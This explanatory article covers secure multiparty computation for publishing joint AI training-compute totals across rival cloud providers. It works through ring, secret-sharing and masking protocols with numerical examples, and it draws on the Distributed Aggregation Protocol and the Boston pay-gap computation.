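# Secure multiparty aggregation of compute statistics across competing cloud providers

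## Why an industry total is wanted and why cloud firms withhold the parts

Secure multiparty aggregation of compute statistics is a possible way for competing cloud companies to publish joint figures on the computation used to train large AI models, while each company keeps its own figures from its rivals and the government. It relies on secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without learning anything beyond what that result and their own inputs imply. Each quarter, the companies might announce how much computation was used for training on their machines in total, or how many very large training runs took place there, without revealing how much each company contributed.

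No cloud provider has announced a pilot of such a scheme, and nobody appears to have published a detailed design for one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cloud firms as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, comes closest. It calls for "privacy-preserving information exchange between compute providers", mainly to catch customers who spread one training run over several clouds, but does not specify a protocol. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have data centres record what their chips do, as evidence for foreign governments that a treaty is being followed. An industry statistic is a more modest aim. Anyone judging the idea has to work from its components and the market it would operate in.

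### Training compute and who supplies it

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over a large body of data, and most of the work consists of multiplications and additions. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such calculation. The training compute of a model is the number of FLOP its developer spent on training it, and a large training run is one that uses more than 10^26 of them. That threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A rough estimate needs four quantities:

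training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Heim and colleagues give the example of about 60,000 Nvidia H100s, then the leading chip, running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the run would total about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. About 38,000 chips running for the same time at the same utilisation would be enough to cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

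Few developers own that many chips. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI rents most of its computation from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The largest suppliers of rented computation are hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres at the greatest scale.

A provider can estimate a customer's compute without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe two ways to do it. In the first, the provider uses its billing records to see which chips it assigned to the customer, then multiplies their combined peak speed by the hours of use and an assumed utilisation. In the second, it reads counters on the chips or measures their memory traffic or power draw. Both methods give an upper limit for any single training run, because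 a customer may divide the chips among several jobs. To attribute the operations to one run, the provider must also classify the workload, for instance by checking for the steady chip use and regular traffic between machines that are typical of large-scale training.

### What the total would be good for

The contributors could publish a sum of training compute, a count of large training runs, or both. A quarterly sum of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, could come from a single run or from sixty runs of 10^25 FLOP each, none of them large by the definition above. The count would be one in the first case and zero in the second. But without the sum, a count of one doesn't show whether the run barely passed the threshold or exceeded it sixfold.

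Researchers currently have to guess at much coarser quantities than these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The number running is less certain, at around 16 million if installation takes one quarter and around 12 million if it takes two. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is then somewhere between 20% and 30%. These estimates do not separate training from inference (running finished models for users).

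A reliable series would help with forecasting. In an illustration from the same Epoch AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of the total, and after that their compute could grow no faster than the supply of new chips allowed. A quarterly training total would help researchers see whether such a slowdown had begun. Heim and colleagues argue that aggregated, anonymised usage data would also help governments address unequal access to computation and market monopolisation, and follow trends in AI development without breaching individual companies' confidentiality.

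Aggregation also limits what the statistic can show. A total does not identify the developer or the model, and it gives no evidence of whether a run was dangerous. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and Heim and colleagues suggest supplementing it with other indicators, such as the kind of training data. A fixed threshold also loses meaning over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Growth in hardware has a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one run at 34% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A rising count of large runs could therefore simply mean that runs of a once exceptional size had become ordinary.

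An inspector also could not use the total to enforce a limit. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach in which each data centre would account for its chip-hours and show that too few remained unexplained for a forbidden run. That requires records for individual sites. A national or industry total does not identify sites, and it omits every firm outside the scheme. Chinese companies, for example, own just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

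### A market of few firms

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data do not cover every owner, and because the figure measures ownership, it gives little indication of how much computation anyone rented out.

Revenue gives a view of the rental side. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for the third quarter of 2026 that give Amazon Web Services 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, or 61% in total. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), using the same research, reports far smaller shares for the next firms, with Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX with its xAI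 business at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. These shares cover all cloud services, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market. Nobody outside the companies has an equivalent table for AI training alone.

A hyperscaler has three main uses for its chips: renting them to outside customers, supplying its own AI laboratory, and running its own products, such as ad selection. Epoch AI considers the split among them quite unclear. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but that includes compute used to sell access to its own Gemini models, so less than half goes to outsiders who rent raw capacity. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and has no cloud division, and it also rents compute from Google and CoreWeave.

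The definition of the total therefore determines who has to take part. A statistic covering only rented computation would leave out Meta's chips and all the training Google does for itself, which is some of the most advanced anywhere. Heim and colleagues want in-house use covered, since a firm could otherwise escape a rule by labelling its training as internal. Covering it is complicated because firms also rent from one another. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller specialised clouds and resells it to its customers, so the total would count the same chip-hours twice if both the owner and the reseller reported them.

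### What a single firm's figure would expose

The most sensitive information in a provider's figure is often what it reveals about a customer. Very few customers can afford a large training run, and the press covers their cloud contracts closely. If Amazon's training compute doubled in one quarter, Anthropic's competitors would suspect that Anthropic was the cause, and they might infer the size and timing of its next model. Some of those competitors are providers themselves. Google supplies cloud capacity to both Anthropic and OpenAI while its own laboratory competes with them.

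Anyone with an estimate of how many chips a provider owns could also use its usage figure to estimate its spare capacity. That information is commercially valuable in a tight market. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026, the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A customer who knew that a provider had idle chips could demand a discount, and a rival who knew that the provider was full could keep its own prices high.

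Rivals can calculate a firm's growth rate from two successive figures, and its market share by dividing its figure by the published total. Publishing the total therefore makes any leaked individual figure more informative. Companies already publish cloud revenue, which TelecomTV reports rose by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google in the third quarter of 2026. But revenue combines AI with storage, databases and ordinary computing, and Google's figure also includes sales of its own chips to other data-centre operators. Training compute figures would give rivals a much clearer view of the part of the business they most want to understand.

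Outsiders can already estimate some of what cloud firms withhold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they estimate chip holdings from capital spending, analysts' figures and Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. They cannot easily tell which customers use the chips or for what tasks, so an MPC scheme would mostly have to protect that usage data.

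Firms also have reason to keep the figures from governments, because foreign customers may fear that a provider's records will reach its home government. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist intelligence work, and to US surveillance orders in 2022 that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They expect the resulting distrust to make providers from countries with oversight regimes less competitive.

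### What firms must report now

In the United States, federal reporting duties have largely ended. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs to the Department of Commerce, along with the compute they used. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough internal networking, had to report their existence and location. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained models above a set threshold. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make some of this reporting routine, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, it would have required quarterly notifications from firms that trained models or acquired clusters above set sizes, and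 quarterly confirmations from covered firms with nothing to declare.

The department had by then collected the first answers to a mandatory survey of major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. A government body therefore held such information on individual firms for a short time. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the department appears never to have issued a final version of the quarterly rule.

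Export controls briefly offered another route. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the January 2025 rule capped chip exports to most countries but allowed more to providers that met security standards and accepted strict reporting. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the department sent a draft replacement for review in February 2026 and withdrew it within weeks without giving a reason. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, but it requires safety frameworks and incident reports from them, not periodic compute figures.

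The European Union requires more, though mostly from developers. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its training compute and give regulators the documentation on request. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Data-centre operators must separately report energy performance if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, a duty that Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent for environmental reporting. Energy is a poor proxy for FLOP because power use does not rise in proportion to the work done, and a site's total consumption does not show how much went to training. Neither set of duties requires cloud providers to publish a joint total of training compute.

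### Privacy of inputs, privacy of outputs, and verification

A government could order every provider to give its figures to a trusted collector, a single body that sees them all and publishes only the sum. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call the general difficulty with such arrangements the recursive oversight problem. In their account, the overseer becomes an even more knowledgeable party that could misuse its information, so somebody must oversee it too. They divide the design of an information flow into several requirements, three of which matter most for compute statistics.

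Input privacy is the ability to process information without being able to read it. In a compute total, it means machines add up the providers' figures without any rival or official seeing them.

Output privacy means that a recipient cannot work out the inputs from the published result. If only two providers took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly, however well the protocol protected the calculation. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the result.

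Input verification lets a recipient check that information comes from a trusted source or has some stated property. A digital signature can show that a figure came from Microsoft and was not altered on the way, but not that Microsoft counted correctly or reported truthfully. Checking the figure itself requires further evidence, such as meter readings or an audit. Bluemke and colleagues observe that keeping inputs and outputs private can conflict with the recipient's need for such assurance.

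MPC is mainly a tool for input privacy. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, serves the same purpose, but Bluemke and colleagues note that it requires heavy computation even for simple tasks. MPC needs less computation but more messages between the parties. Adding a few quarterly figures does not require much of either.

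## How a sum is computed without revealing the numbers in it

In all the protocols for adding private numbers, each party hides its number behind random ones that cancel out in the sum. The protocols differ in who holds the random numbers. That determines who would have to collude (pool information they were supposed to keep apart) to uncover a figure, and what happens when a party stops responding.

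One invented example can illustrate all of these methods. Five cloud providers, A to E, carry out 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of training in a quarter, where one unit is 10^26 FLOP. They want to publish the total, 100, without revealing their individual figures. They do their arithmetic modulo 1,000, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 999. For example, 700 + 500 is 200, and 20 − 50 is 970. Adding a random number from 0 to 999 to any figure then gives a result that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so the result reveals nothing about the figure. The modulus must be larger than any total the group might reach, or the total will wrap around and come out too small.

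### The ring protocol

The simplest protocol passes a running total around a ring. *Tools for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining* (Clifton, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a standard first example of MPC. Provider A picks a random number, say 617, adds its own 40 and sends 657 to B. B adds 30 and sends 687 to C, C adds 15 and sends 702 to D, D adds 10 and sends 712 to E, and E adds 5 and returns 717 to A. A subtracts 617 and announces 100. Providers B to E each receive one number, which could correspond to any running total because they do not know 617.

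The protection fails if a provider's two neighbours share the totals they sent to it and received from it. B sent 687 to C, and D received 702 from C, so together they can work out that C's figure is 15. C could not detect this. Clifton and colleagues therefore state the protocol only for three or more parties who do not collude.

The remedy is for each provider to split its number into random parts and send each part around the group in a different order, so that nobody has the same neighbour twice. Five providers can form only two such rings, for example A-B-C-D-E and A-C-E-B-D. Together, these give every provider all four others as neighbours. All four of C's rivals would then have to work together to expose its figure, which they could find anyway by subtracting their own from the published total. However, each provider has to be online when its turn comes. If D's machine fails halfway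 round, the group has to start again with fresh random numbers.

### Additive secret sharing

Additive secret sharing does away with the ring. Each contributor, meaning an organisation that supplies a private figure, splits its number into several random-looking pieces called secret shares. It sends each share to a different computing server, a machine that holds shares and carries out the protocol. With three servers the steps are:

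1. Provider A picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, here 512 and 803.
2. It calculates the third share so that all three add up to its figure: 40 − 512 − 803 = −1,275, which is 725 modulo 1,000.
3. It sends one share to each server over an encrypted connection. The other providers do the same with their own figures.
4. Each server adds the five shares it has received and announces only the sum.
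5. The recipient, whoever is to have the final result, adds the three sums.

| Provider | Figure | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 512 | 803 | 725 |
| B | 30 | 117 | 268 | 645 |
| C | 15 | 904 | 350 | 761 |
| D | 10 | 631 | 77 | 302 |
| E | 5 | 289 | 446 | 270 |
| Total modulo 1,000 | 100 | 453 | 944 | 703 |

The three server totals add up to 2,100, or 100 modulo 1,000. The method works because addition gives the same answer in any order. Each provider's row adds up to its figure, so all fifteen shares add up to the sum of the five figures, whether one adds them by row or by column.

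Someone who sees only two of a number's three shares learns nothing about the number. Suppose servers 1 and 2 pool their shares of provider A's figure, 512 and 803, which add up to 315 modulo 1,000. The missing share must be 725 if A's figure is 40, 775 if it is 90, and 685 if it is 0. Every possible figure corresponds to exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values were equally likely when A drew its random numbers. Someone who already thought A's figure was probably between 35 and 45 therefore has no reason to change that estimate after seeing both shares. No amount of computing power would help, because the two shares contain no information about the figure.

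The argument depends on using new random numbers every time. If A used 512 and 803 again the next quarter and its training grew from 40 to 52 units, the operator of server 3 would see A's share rise from 725 to 737 and could work out that training had grown by 12 units. The operator still wouldn't know the amount of training in either quarter, but a rival may be more interested in the growth.

Two shares are enough if there are only two servers. One share is a random mask and the other is the masked figure. Employers in Boston used this method to measure pay gaps across the city.

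A missing contributor causes little trouble. If E sends nothing, each server adds four shares and the result is 95. The servers must agree on which providers took part, because a partial failure makes the result wrong. If only E's third share were lost, the server totals would be 453, 944 and 433, and the published figure would be 830. Losing a server is worse, because the providers have to submit again. Without server 3, the totals 453 and 944 reveal no more about the industry's training than two shares reveal about A's.

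### Shamir's threshold

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a number into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it, while k − 1 of them reveal "absolutely no information" about it. When k is 2, the method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. A provider can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at its figure and give each server a different point on the line.

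In general the provider picks a random polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where s is the secret figure and the other coefficients are random. Server 1 receives f(1), server 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any k servers can work out the polynomial from their points and evaluate it at zero, which gives s. Rebuilding it involves division, and division works reliably in this kind of arithmetic only if the modulus p is a prime number. The example therefore needs 997 in place of 1,000.

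With three servers and a threshold of two, the polynomial is a line. Provider A, whose figure is 40, picks the slope 333. Its shares are 40 + 333 = 373 for server 1, 706 for server 2, and 1,039 for server 3, which is 42 modulo 997. Server 1 can't determine the figure alone, because a line through its point could meet the axis at any value. Servers 1 and 2 together can subtract 373 from 706 to get the slope, 333, then subtract the slope from 373 to recover 40.

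Shamir's shares can be added like additive shares, because the sum of five lines is another line, whose value at zero is the sum of the five figures. If B to E choose slopes of 128, 701, 254 and 475, the three servers' totals are 994, 891 and 788. If server 3 then fails, the sum can still be recovered from the other two totals. They fall by 103 from server 1 to server 2, so the value at zero is 994 + 103 = 1,097, or 100 modulo 997.

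This resilience makes collusion easier. Any two of the three servers can rebuild the industry total, but they can also rebuild every provider's figure, as the servers just did with A's. The additive scheme would have required all three to collude. With n servers and a threshold of k, the group can lose n − k servers and still get its answer, and it can tolerate k − 1 colluding servers. Raising k therefore protects against more colluders but allows fewer servers to fail. *How to Share a Secret* recommends threshold schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a fair description of cloud companies, and warns that requiring unanimity would let any single member paralyse the group. For a quarterly statistic that nobody needs urgently, a delay may well matter less than a leak, which would favour a high threshold.

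### Masks that cancel in pairs

Both kinds of sharing require several servers under separate control. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs only one. It was designed to let a company combine updates to a machine-learning model from many mobile phones without seeing any individual phone's update.

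Each pair of contributors first agrees on a secret random number. One of the two adds it to its figure, the other subtracts it, and the server receives only the results. Providers A, B and C are enough to show how it works. Let A and B agree on 214, A and C on 590, and B and C on 377. Modulo 1,000, they send:

- A: 40 + 214 + 590 = 844
- B: 30 − 214 + 377 = 193
- C: 15 − 590 − 377 = −952, which is 48

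The server adds the masked figures 844, 193 and 48 to get 1,085, which is 85 modulo 1,000. This equals the sum of the original figures, 40, 30 and 15, because each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server can do this alone, and the providers could even publish their masked figures and let anyone add them. To learn A's figure, the server would need both of A's masks, so B and C would both have to help it.

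A dropout is harder to handle here than with servers and shares. If C disappears after the masks are agreed, the server has only 844 and 193, which add up to 37 instead of the correct 70, because the masks that A and B shared with C have nothing to cancel them. In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, each mask comes from a short random seed, and the contributors split the seeds among themselves in advance with Shamir's scheme. If C fails to report, enough of the others send the server their shares of C's seeds for it to reconstruct the masks, 590 and 377, and subtract them.

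But *FederBoost* (2020), a later paper on a protocol for training decision-tree models, explains how a dishonest server could exploit this repair. The server could receive C's 48, claim that C had dropped out, and ask for C's seeds. Adding 590 and 377 to 48 gives 1,015, which reveals C's figure of 15. To prevent this, each contributor adds a second, personal random mask and shares its seed as well. For any one contributor, honest participants will help remove either the pairwise masks or the personal mask, but never both. If C really dropped out, the server has no masked figure from C to uncover. If C did report, the server can remove only C's personal mask, and the pairwise masks cancel out in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that privacy is preserved even if any subset of users drops out at any time.

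*Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) compared three masking protocols, including the original one, and found that their running time rose quickly with the share of participants who dropped out. Phones often lose their connection, but cloud companies seldom do. *FederBoost* assumes that large organisations will stay until the end, which allows it to use a much simpler version. That version would probably suffice for a quarterly total, because if one of five providers failed to report, the group could wait a day and try again. If a provider withdrew for commercial reasons, the remaining four would have to decide whether a total without it was still worth publishing.

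### The ideal trusted party

The protocols hide different things from different combinations of people, so cryptographers judge them all against the same standard, an imaginary trusted party. Everyone privately gives this party a number, and it calculates the result correctly, sends it to the agreed recipients and reveals nothing else. A protocol is secure if nobody learns more by taking part in it than they would by dealing with the trusted party.

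To prove that a protocol meets the standard, one shows that a party learns nothing from the messages beyond what its own input and the result already reveal. As Clifton and colleagues describe it, a party that knows only its input and the result must be able to generate a set of messages that is as likely as the set it sees. More formally, for any group of parties that the protocol should withstand, let x be the group's inputs and y the result. The protocol is secure against the group if some efficient procedure, called a simulator, can use x and y alone to produce a record that nobody can distinguish from what the group sees in a real run.

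This version of the test covers semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. Parties who break the protocol require a stricter version, which must also rule out false messages sent to disrupt the calculation or provoke a revealing answer.

In the five-provider example, suppose servers 1 and 2 collude and also learn server 3's total, so they see ten shares and the number 703. A simulator given only the final result, 100, can draw ten random numbers and choose an eleventh that brings the sum to 100. Its output has exactly the same distribution as what the servers see, so additive sharing reveals nothing to them beyond the result. The ring does reveal more when B and D collude. They see C's incoming and outgoing messages, which differ by 15, and a simulator given only B's 30, D's 10 and the total of 100 cannot determine that difference.

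Pairwise masks hide the numbers in a weaker sense. The masks are generated from seeds and only look random, so someone with unlimited computing power could distinguish them from truly random numbers. Ordinary encrypted web traffic relies on essentially the same assumption, that attackers have limited computing power.

The definition covers only input privacy. The trusted party would not check the figures or stop a provider from subtracting its own figure from the total, and a secure protocol does not do so either. Clifton and colleagues note that the first provider in the ring can learn the sum of the others' figures this way. They do not count this as a flaw in the protocol, because a provider could do the same with the total however it was computed.

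### Why comparisons cost more than sums

Sums take little work because each server can add its own shares without communicating with the others. In the additive example, the providers send fifteen shares, each server performs four additions a quarter, and the servers announce three totals. Multiplying every figure by a known constant is just as easy, so the providers could also have the servers compute an average or convert the total to other units.

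Multiplying two secret numbers is harder than adding them. If servers 1, 2 and 3 hold shares a₁, a₂, a₃ of one number and b₁, b₂, b₃ of another, the product (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) has nine terms. Each server can calculate only the term made from its own two shares, such as a₁b₁ for server 1. The other six terms combine shares from different servers, such as a₁b₂, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages to obtain them.

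Comparisons need many such steps. To find out whether B trained more than A, the servers could subtract their shares of A's figure from their shares of B's. This would give them shares of −10, which is 990 modulo 1,000, but no server's own share reveals whether the hidden difference is 990 or 10. The servers must first convert the hidden number into binary digits and then combine the digits using logical operations. Each logical AND of two secret digits is a multiplication.

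*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication needs of the two main families of general-purpose MPC. With secret sharing, an addition requires no communication, while a multiplication has to wait for a message to cross the network and back. Multiplications that depend on one another must run one after another. Over the public internet, each round trip takes from a few milliseconds to a few hundred, so a comparison with ten successive rounds could take a second or more. The other family uses garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a whole logic circuit and another evaluates it without seeing the values inside. This avoids most of the waiting but sends more data, at 32 bytes for every AND operation. A standard circuit for comparing two 64-bit numbers has about 64 AND operations, so it requires roughly two kilobytes.

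This overhead is serious for machine learning, where a single task can involve millions of multiplications. Liu and colleagues tested garbled circuits and secret sharing by multiplying a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers by a list of 1,024, which takes a little over a million multiplications. With faster network hardware and software rewritten to suit it, garbled circuits ran about 4.5 times faster and secret sharing about 10 times faster than on an ordinary local network. However, the two servers had to be side by side, which makes it hard to keep them under separate control. They estimate that homomorphic encryption needs at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as MPC.

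A few companies comparing a few numbers would hardly notice the extra computation. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) describes a 2008 auction of sugar-beet contracts in Denmark, in which 1,229 farmers could bid at 4,000 different prices. Three servers used Shamir's scheme to find the price at which supply met demand. They repeatedly halved the range of prices, so they needed only about twelve secure comparisons. The calculation took around half an hour on the hardware of the time, and the servers spent most of that decrypting the bids.

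The second case is closer to cloud statistics. In 2011 a trade association of Estonian technology companies twice collected confidential figures such as profits and labour costs from its members and published industry benchmarks. Three member companies hosted the servers, which used additive sharing. The servers sorted the values for each indicator, and sorting consists almost entirely of comparisons. According to Talviste, one person administered all three servers for lack of resources and could have reconstructed the original figures. The computation ran without difficulty, but the association's board later decided that it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open way of collecting the data.

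The basic compute statistics would need no secure comparisons. Each provider can check on its own premises which training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP and submit the count, and the servers add up the counts just as they add up the FLOP. Secure comparisons become necessary if the group wants a median, a ranking, or to know whether a run split across providers exceeds the threshold in total.

### Two-server aggregation in production

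Software makers now regularly use additive sharing between two servers, on a very large scale, to learn how people use their programs without collecting data on individuals. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues are preparing the main design, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet (*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, 2026).

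In DAP, each contributor splits its measurement into two shares and encrypts one for each of two servers, the Leader and the Helper. It sends both shares to the Leader, which forwards the Helper's share but cannot read it. The servers use a cryptographic proof to check that each hidden value is within the permitted range, and then each server adds up its shares. The recipient combines the two sums to get the total. Individual values stay private if at least one server follows the protocol, but the total is guaranteed to be correct only if both do. A failed upload does not delay the result, because the servers add whatever shares have arrived. Losing either server does delay it, because DAP uses exactly two servers and needs both.

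The best-documented service is Divvi Up, run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that it has processed more than 4.5 billion measurements in over three years, with peaks above 450 million in a week. Mozilla uses it to collect Firefox statistics that would otherwise risk revealing which websites people visit. Splitting a measurement into shares takes less than a millisecond on the user's device. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) estimates that running a Helper for 100 million measurements a week costs about $2,000 a month, or roughly half a cent per thousand measurements. These are the operator's own figures, but Divvi Up's software is open source, so others can test at least the claims about speed.

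DAP was not yet a finished standard in October 2026, although the slides for the ISRG talk describe it as one. According to the revision history in Pitman, Patton and colleagues' May 2026 version, the working group began its final review in September 2025 and asked for changes that December. The October draft was still waiting for its write-up, the step before it passes to the IETF's leadership. DAP depends on a separate document for its cryptography, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, which the IRTF, a sister organisation of the IETF, put to a vote of its steering group on 18 October.

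Cloud providers could use this software for a quarterly total with few technical changes and a negligible computing bill, but it suits them poorly in other respects. Geoghegan and colleagues write that reasonable privacy requires a large number of contributors, and a hyperscaler total would have perhaps five. A reviewer of the cryptography document described the extreme case, in which the two server operators are also the only contributors, and a dishonest one can subtract its own number from the total to get the honest one's. DAP also lets the recipient collect each batch only once and rejects late submissions, so a provider that found a mistake after publication could not have the quarter recalculated.

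Jones and Geoghegan say that the hardest obstacle for earlier users of MPC was finding an independent organisation to run the second server. ISRG offers to be that organisation, but a cloud statistic would also require unusual care in choosing where the servers run. The Helper in the cost estimate runs in an Amazon data centre. If the Leader ran there too, Amazon would host both halves of its competitors' figures, and Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious employee of a cloud company in that position could read both servers' memory. Most organisations can avoid this by renting from two different clouds, but for this statistic both clouds might be contributors.

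## The Boston pay-gap computation

Since 2015, employers in Greater Boston have used MPC to total what they pay women and men in each type of job, without showing one another their payrolls. They faced much the same problem as the cloud providers would, because dozens of organisations wanted a joint total of confidential figures and no one was willing to hold the data. They solved it with additive secret sharing between two parties, a university and the body that commissioned the study.

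### Why the data collection stalled

In 2013 the mayor of Boston pledged to make the city the best in the country for working women by closing its gender pay gap. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, took on measuring progress. Boston University researchers described the early difficulties in a talk recorded in the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018). More than 200 companies signed the Council's pledge to contribute pay data to a report by a third party. In return, the report would not identify any employer's data.

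The original plan relied on a trusted collector, but the prospective collector's lawyers objected that 200 companies and their employees could sue if hackers stole the data. Removing the names would not have helped much, because anyone could match a publicly traded company's known staff numbers and salary spending to its entry.

In *PETs in Practice*, a case study for the Open Data Institute, Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) report that employers, too, feared legal and commercial exposure if they shared payroll data, though they supported the project in principle. Other organisations that the Council asked to look after the data worried that they and the employers could be sued. Boston University, which already worked with the city, heard about the deadlock and suggested MPC.

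The first collection came two years after the idea. The University's researchers spent much of that time explaining the method to executives who had never heard of it, and the rest adapting it for staff who worked with spreadsheets and web browsers.

### The protocol

*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the system and the alternatives the researchers rejected. A ring of employers would have had to keep its software running for days or weeks, and start again after a single correction. The researchers also built a two-server prototype with Viff, an existing MPC package, but both servers had to be online at the same time, and the Council did not have the expertise to run one. The University could have run the Council's server, but then employers would have had to trust the University with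 everything. A commercial service with three servers was also available, but the servers were outside the United States, and employers might not have known what legal remedy they had if the operators colluded.

In the system they chose, the employers are the contributors, Boston University runs the only server, and the Council is the recipient. One round of data collection works as follows:

1. The Council creates a pair of encryption keys. It gives the public key, which can only lock messages, to the University and keeps the private key, which unlocks them. It also emails every employer a code for the session.
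2. Employer i has a secret figure dᵢ. Its browser picks a random mask mᵢ and calculates the masked figure rᵢ = dᵢ + mᵢ.
3. The browser encrypts the mask with the Council's public key and sends both the masked figure and the encrypted mask to the University.
4. The University adds up the masked figures to get R.
5. The Council downloads R and the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks and adds them up to get M. It then calculates R − M, which is the sum of the employers' figures.

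The actual arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, but modulo 1,000 is enough for an example. Suppose three employers pay their female managers 40, 30 and 15 units of salary:

| Employer | Salaries | Mask (for the Council) | Masked figure (for the University) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 512 | 552 |
| 2 | 30 | 867 | 897 |
| 3 | 15 | 204 | 219 |
| Total modulo 1,000 | 85 | 583 | 668 |

The Council subtracts 583 from 668 to get the total, 85. Each employer fills in a table broken down by gender and job category, and the browser masks every cell separately. An average salary requires two such totals, one for earnings and one for the number of employees.

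This is additive sharing with two shares, rᵢ for the University and −mᵢ for the Council, which add up to dᵢ modulo 1,000. For employer 1, the University's share is 552 and the Council's is −512, or 488 modulo 1,000. They add up to 1,040, which is 40 modulo 1,000. Subtracting the total of the masks is the same as adding the total of the Council's shares.

The protocol differs from the textbook version only in that the masks pass through the University's server in encrypted form, much as the Leader in DAP forwards shares that only the Helper can read. The Council therefore needs no server and has to be online only twice, to open the session and to compute the result. Employers can submit at any time while the session is open.

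The University stores every masked figure alongside its encrypted mask, so only the secrecy of the Council's private key protects the data there. Someone who copied the database and later obtained the key could work out every employer's figures. Lapets and colleagues leave it to the Council to destroy its copy of the key after the computation, if the parties have agreed to this.

### What employers have to assume

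The protocol protects the figures if both parties are semi-honest and do not collude. Lapets and colleagues justify these assumptions by pointing to the parties' interests. The Council started the study and wants it to succeed, and the University depends on a reputation for integrity. Neither has an obvious use for a company's payroll data, and possessing it would expose either party to legal liability.

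The assumption that the University is semi-honest matters in practice because its server also supplies the web page that masks the salaries. A dishonest university could alter the page to send the unmasked salaries as well. The researchers published the code for outsiders to inspect, but an employer would still have to check that its browser had received the same code.

A protocol secure against malicious parties would have offered more protection, but Lapets and colleagues decided against one because it would have required a list of participants in advance or a way to tell which input came from whom. They preferred to let an unknown number of employers join and to avoid linking submissions to names. The system does need to recognise repeat submissions, so the browser turns each user's email address into a scrambled code, and the server stores the data under that code.

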